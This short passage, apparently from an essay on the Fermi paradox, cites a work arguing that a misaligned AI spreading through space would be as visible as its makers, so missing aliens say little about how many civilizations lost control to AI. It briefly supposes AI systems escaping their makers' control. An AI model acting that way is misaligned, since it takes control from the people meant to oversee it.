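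Astronomers can't check these rates by looking for surviving civilizations. In *Superintelligence 27*, Kenzi Amodei points out that a misaligned AI that spread through space would be just as visible as its makers would have been. The lack of visible aliens suggests that few civilizations in view have expanded on that scale, but it doesn't show how many of the others lost control to AI.
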